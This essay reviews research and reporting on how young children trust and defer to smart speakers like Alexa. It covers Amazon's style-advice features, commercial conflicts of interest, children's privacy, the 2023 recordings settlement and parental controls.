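Selective trust studies make children choose between sources, so a child who slightly prefers Alexa may give the same answer as one who would never doubt it. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust with surveys or a thumbs up or down, which show whether children trust a device but not how they reached that judgement. From a review of earlier work, the paper also concludes that children often think conversational agents are more knowledgeable and reliable than they are.

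An experiment can measure deference only if it lets children check what they are told. Scientific American describes one that let 122 children aged four to seven do this. The children saw statements on a tablet, some true ("Hippos swim in water") and some absurd ("Hippos swim in outer space"), in what looked like an e-book or a search engine. The researchers wanted to know whether children who had seen unreliable information would fact-check a new claim more. None of the experiments in the table let children check claims in that way.

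### Questions without a right answer

None of these experiments tested what worried Botsman most, a child letting a machine make an everyday choice. Whether Grace should wear the pink dress has no right answer, unlike the distance to the moon, which a device may well give more accurately than a parent. Astor's questions about other people come closest, but they were about how to interpret somebody's behaviour, and the child didn't have to do anything about it.

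Surveys of older children give closer evidence of whether children delegate decisions to AI. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026 for *Talking to machines*, and 78% had used an AI assistant. In *Who's Raising Our Children*, Leaver (2026) reports that 54% used AI for personal or social reasons, and a third of these had asked it what to do in a particular situation. In Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to for millions of children*, 40% of children who had used chatbots had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned.

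Older children ask machines what to do, and many are relaxed about the answers, but these surveys don't show what a child does with the advice. This wouldn't be hard to test with younger children and smaller decisions. A researcher could ask a child which of two dresses she prefers, have a smart speaker recommend the other one, and see which she puts on. To separate the machine's influence from the effect of any suggestion, a parent or a stranger would have to make the same recommendation to other children.

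## The company behind the voice, and what designers and parents can do

Botsman's main example of a machine whose advice serves its seller is the Echo Look, a $199 camera with Alexa built in that Amazon unveiled in April 2017. The user stood in front of it, asked "Alexa, how do I look?" and got a full-length photograph. A feature called Style Check compared two photographs and picked the better outfit, using machine learning and advice from fashion specialists. Botsman explains in Gulf News that Amazon kept the pictures in its cloud until the user deleted them. Alexa could also recommend clothes to buy, including some from Amazon's own labels, Lark & Ro and North Eleven.

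Amazon doesn't sell anything by telling someone which of her two dresses looks better, but it has a commercial interest in suggesting a third, and in the photographs she submits. *Amazon Echo Look No More*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, quotes a colleague's 2017 observation that regular users would be giving Amazon a record of their entire closet. Botsman doesn't claim to have caught Style Check favouring Amazon's clothes, but a conflict of interest is a reason to check advice even when the advice is good. A shop assistant has the same conflict, but it is more obvious to the customer because she knows she is in a shop.

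The Look did badly. Amazon stopped selling it in 2019 and told its few thousand users the next year that the camera and its app would stop working on 24 July 2020. But Amazon kept the style advice. VentureBeat's *Amazon discontinues the Echo Look and migrates AI style recommendations* reported that people could now ask any Alexa device, "Alexa, what should I wear?" and get suggestions based on the weather, their shopping preferences and other factors. Grace had asked almost exactly that in 2017, when the speaker in her kitchen had little to base an answer on. Three years later, Alexa could use shopping preferences to answer. Dave Limp, then the head of Amazon's devices business, had described the company's interest in 2019, saying, "We want to make money when you use the device."

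### Trusting Alexa without trusting Amazon

Many adults know whose voice they are hearing and trust it anyway, so making sure people know may not be enough. In *She's not listening they are*, Hertog and Fetterolf (2023) describe their interviews with 16 American Alexa users, all childless and in their twenties or thirties. Many were certain that Amazon was listening through the device, and all but one disapproved of its data collection, according to Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022).

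They kept using Alexa partly because they felt resigned and partly because they thought of Alexa as somebody other than Amazon. They tended to say "she" when pleased with the assistant and "it" when talking about the company. "We hate Jeff Bezos, but we separate Alexa from Jeff Bezos," one said. Some also set limits, such as switching the device off during certain conversations.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that adults can know about the company and still trust the voice. Botsman emphasizes that Grace didn't know Amazon was behind Alexa. If Grace is like these adults, telling her might have changed less than one would hope.

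A company's name may have more effect when people have to say it. *Hey, Alexa! Are You Trustworthy?* (Zewe, 2022) describes experiments at the MIT Media Lab with 34 families, a total of 92 people aged 4 to 69. Each family worked through a list of 24 things to try with an Amazon Echo, a Google Home and a social robot called Jibo. In the second experiment, the researchers changed the word that activates the Echo from "Alexa" to "Amazon" and gave the families information about each manufacturer. People then considered Google more trustworthy than Amazon, although the two speakers were very similar. Anastasia Ostrowski, who led the study, said the change had also "drastically" affected how competent and companionable the Amazon device seemed, though its abilities had not changed.

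The researchers changed the wake word and described the manufacturers at the same time, so either could have produced the effect. The results are also for whole families, so they don't show whether a four-year-old noticed anything. Still, Ostrowski's interpretation is plausible. She said a personal name can mislead people by hiding the link between a device and the company that receives their data.

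Parents can try this at home by changing the wake word to "Amazon". Amazon's *How parents can use Alexa devices with their kids*, an older guide on the company's website, says they can do this in the Alexa app. It recommends the change for rooms with several Echos or families with a relative called Alexa, and doesn't mention transparency. A child would then have to say, "Amazon, what should I wear?" An older child might find that odd and wonder why a shop is answering, but a three-year-old who has never heard of the shop would probably take "Amazon" for another first name.

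### Strangers, burglars and brothers

Children worry about who might be listening to them, but they seldom think of a company. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, collected questionnaires from 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools and interviewed 28 children aged about 6 to 11 in small groups. Of the children who filled in the questionnaire, 92% had a smart speaker at home, and 71% said they would be upset if strangers could hear everything they said to it. Only 34% said the same about people in their own home, though most of the children interviewed disliked that idea too. One child didn't want a brother to hear their song choices because he would make fun of them.

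The interviewed children imagined hackers, burglars and a murderer listening in, and Alexas passing secrets to one another until the whole world knew. None seemed aware that outside companies might already have some of their data through "skills", add-on programs for Alexa. A few did mention companies. One speculated that the manufacturer might control the speaker, and another wrote that Alexa listens and "tells the company that it works for". One of the oldest boys thought Google's speaker would be good to trust as long as Google, rather than a third party, had made it.

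Another of the older boys came closest to Botsman's point about motives when his group discussed why nobody would confide in Alexa. He said parents would probably do something about a child's problem, but Alexa would just "give you adverts for like, anti-crying material". However, this was one remark in a study of 28 children, and he was several years older than Grace. The children also came from fairly well-off areas, and the researchers relied on what they said about themselves.

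Experiments on location tracking suggest that younger children may not object even when they understand that somebody can follow them. Writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Girouard and Gelman describe studies in which they taught children aged 4 to 17, and adults, how a tracking device works. They checked that the children understood that somebody with a computer could find a backpack or dog with the tracker on it, then asked whether it was all right to track something that belonged to someone else. Adults consistently disapproved, but children under about 11 thought almost entirely of how useful it would be for finding lost things.

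In *The Roles of Privacy and Trust in Children's Evaluations and Explanations*, one of these studies, Gelman, Cuneo and colleagues (2021) also asked about a stranger looking at somebody's online photos, which does not benefit the owner. Younger children were again untroubled. They often held the user responsible for whatever happened to information online: "Well if they put it there then they know." A child who reasons like this will blame herself rather than the company when it misuses her data. Michigan Medicine's *How do kids understand digital privacy?* reports that in later interviews, too, younger children were less concerned about what companies do with data.

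These results don't fully agree with the Scottish ones. Most of the Scottish children would have been upset by strangers listening, and the 11-year-olds were less likely to be upset than the younger ones, the reverse of the trend with trackers. But the questions were quite different, since a tracker on a backpack has an obvious use and a stranger hearing everything you say at home sounds threatening. Children seem to judge the situation they can picture, which is unlikely to be a retailer storing voice recordings on a server.

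### Would explaining the company help?

A parent could leave the speaker out and explain that there is a company behind the voice. Botsman doesn't say in the essay whether she tried this with Grace.

If a parent did explain, and the child then said she wouldn't ask Alexa again, teaching would seem to have worked better than confiscating the device. The child could also use what she learned at a friend's house, where her mother doesn't choose the devices.

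But she might only have noticed that her mother disapproved. She might ask again the next day, just as the adults in Hertog and Fetterolf's study kept using Alexa even though they knew far more. It is also unclear how a small child would understand a company that speaks through a machine. Some of the Scottish children, who were older, thought there might be "someone inside" the speaker with feelings to hurt, and one explained Alexa's cleverness by saying that a really smart man had plugged himself into it. A child who thinks like this could imagine a crowd of strangers inside the speaker, which would be a good reason to stop talking to it but one unrelated to conflicts of interest.

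A child who fully understood Amazon's interests would not need to give up Alexa. She would keep asking about the weather, since Amazon has no obvious reason to mislead her about it, and become warier about shopping, because Amazon has an obvious interest in what she buys. That is a lot to ask of a very young child. Until she can manage it, removing Alexa has the advantage of not depending on what she understands.

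### What designers built

Botsman complains of "few checks and balances" and "very few tools" to help children judge a machine's advice, but she doesn't say what a good check or tool would be. The best candidate is in the MIT study she cites, where Druga and colleagues suggested that an assistant should explain why it can't answer, and should distinguish between not understanding a question and not having the information. They wanted to help children rephrase their questions, but the idea also works well for Grace's choice between two dresses. If the Echo had replied "I can't see your dresses", Grace would have learned about one of its limits, and the choice would have remained hers.

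The same paper proposed that assistants imitate a child's way of speaking to build rapport. Ostrowski's team, from the same laboratory, recommended warm, outgoing and thoughtful personalities. These proposals may make a device more pleasant to use, but they also make it easier to forget who built it.

Mattel, the toy company, had planned a more ambitious device called Aristotle. It was to start as a baby monitor in a child's room, then play games and read stories, and eventually help with homework. Raicu's *Parenting, Politeness, Poets, and Priests* (2018) recounts that the public reacted badly and that Mattel had cancelled it by October 2017, the month of Botsman's essay. Jennifer Radesky, a paediatrician, objected that a piece of technology might become "the most responsive household member to a crying child". Her objection, which is about displacing parents, would apply even if Aristotle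 never recommended anything. Cancelling the product prevented children from delegating choices to it, as putting a device away in a closet does.

The following spring, Amazon (2018) announced a children's version of Alexa with parental controls and an Echo Dot Kids Edition. Its Magic Word feature rewarded children for saying "please" with replies such as "Thanks for asking so nicely." This addresses Grace telling Alexa to shut up, but not her asking it what to wear. Raicu doubted that the feature would teach much if "please" became another password for the machine. Most of the Scottish children already thought it was wrong to be rude to Alexa, so rudeness may not have been a large problem. Andries and Robertson also note that when a device thanks children for their manners, they may take it as a sign that the device has a will of its own. If so, the feature could make it harder for them to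 recognize the company behind the device.

The 2018 release also encouraged children to delegate choices, by offering age-appropriate suggestions when a child said "Alexa, I'm bored." On Day 3 Grace had asked what she should do today, and six months after the essay Amazon was advertising a feature that answered that kind of question. The suggestions may well have been good. KQED's *Is Alexa Basically an A.I. Mary Poppins Now?* reports that if a child said she was sad, the new version would offer a song or suggest talking to a friend, which is better than adverts for anti-crying material. But children sometimes have to work out for themselves what to do when they are bored, and a device that always offers a suggestion gives them less practice.

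### The recordings case

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* sets out the allegations, which go back to May 2018, when the children's products came out. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete recordings or transcripts when people asked. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, according to the Sun Journal, so the penalty came to about $31 per child.

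The case revealed a commercial interest that the essay had not described. Botsman had worried that Alexa would sell things to her daughter. The FTC, the consumer regulator that pursued the case with the Justice Department, pointed out that children's speech differs from adults', so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. On the FTC's account, a child's recordings were useful to Amazon even if she asked only about horses and the weather and never bought anything.

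The settlement requires Amazon to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. If a parent asks Amazon to delete a child's recordings, the company may not use them to improve its products. No term of the settlement limits what Alexa may recommend to a child, including which dress to wear and where to buy another.

The case supports Hertog and Fetterolf's doubts about leaving the problem to individuals. A parent who read the privacy settings and asked Amazon to delete her child's recordings had done everything anyone could reasonably expect, but according to the complaint, the deletion request sometimes didn't work.

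### Child settings for Alexa+

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around generative AI and called the new version Alexa+. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that it was free for all Amazon Prime members by October 2026. Alexa+ can hold a conversation without needing its wake word before every reply. Amazon's pages and ConnectSafely's *Parent's Guide to Amazon Parent Dashboard* (2025) describe several controls for children.

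| Control | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Child profile or Kids Mode | Gives answers and content meant for children; setting up Amazon Kids requires a parent's consent | Unsuitable material, privacy |
| Voice shopping | Disabled when Alexa recognises a child's profile | Spending |
| Time limits | Restrict how long a child can use the device | Overuse |
| Activity review | Lets parents look back at what a child asked, including Alexa+ conversations | Supervision |

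The shopping control, which Amazon describes in *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa*, would have stopped Grace's order for blueberries. It is the kind of check Botsman found missing, and it deals with the part of her story that involved money. Nothing in the table would have changed what happened when Grace asked about her dresses, though her mother could have read the exchange afterwards.

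In *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, Magid (2025) asked the children's version of Alexa about birth control. It replied that this was best discussed with "a trusted grown-up like a parent or doctor". (Magid wrote for ConnectSafely, which receives money from Amazon Kids.) Designers could similarly have Alexa hand everyday choices back to the child, perhaps by asking "Which one do you like?" before giving any opinion. This would be a small change, and a child who wanted to play rather than be told what to choose would still get a reply.

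Amazon's newer features for children mostly take the opposite approach. Amazon's *About the New Explore with Alexa* describes conversations on "virtually any topic" in which the child asks the first question, and Alexa then guides the discussion and suggests new topics. A curious child could learn a great deal this way, but she would be letting the machine choose what to explore next. Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa* describes a more balanced feature, which requires a paid subscription and lets children contribute ideas for the plot and characters.

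### Parents who want a co-parent

Botsman meant her title as a warning, but other parents liked the idea. The writer Alexandra Samuel called her Echo a "fantasy co-parent" in The Wall Street Journal. Her family used it to manage screen time, help with homework and get the children to bed. *The Google family home*, a 2025 paper, quotes Google's promotion of its own system as "your partner in parenting", whereas the guide on Amazon's site says that Alexa is not designed to replace parents.

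Samuel and Botsman disagree less than their wording suggests. When an Echo announces that screen time is over, it is enforcing a limit a parent chose, whereas Grace was asking the machine to choose for her. A family could welcome the first use and discourage the second without contradiction.

The best evidence on what happens in ordinary homes comes from *Parenting with Alexa*, for which Beneteau, Boone and colleagues gave smart speakers to 10 families for four weeks. They interviewed each family before and after, and recorded parents and children using the speaker together. It sometimes caused conflict, but it also got family members talking, and parents used it to further their own goals for their children. The researchers attribute these effects to the speaker being a shared device that anybody in the room could use. A smart speaker in the kitchen is less private than a phone, so a parent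 who overhears a bad answer, or a child's question about dresses, can join in.

The four-week study was too short to show whether children come to rely on the machine for decisions, and it wasn't designed to find out. Mascheroni (2024), who also studied families with smart speakers, is more cautious. She found that family members used the devices both to reinforce and to subvert existing power relations at home, but she argues that the speakers also shift power from people to machines by collecting more data about everyday life. Parents can respond to a child's question, but they have very little control over the data the speakers collect.
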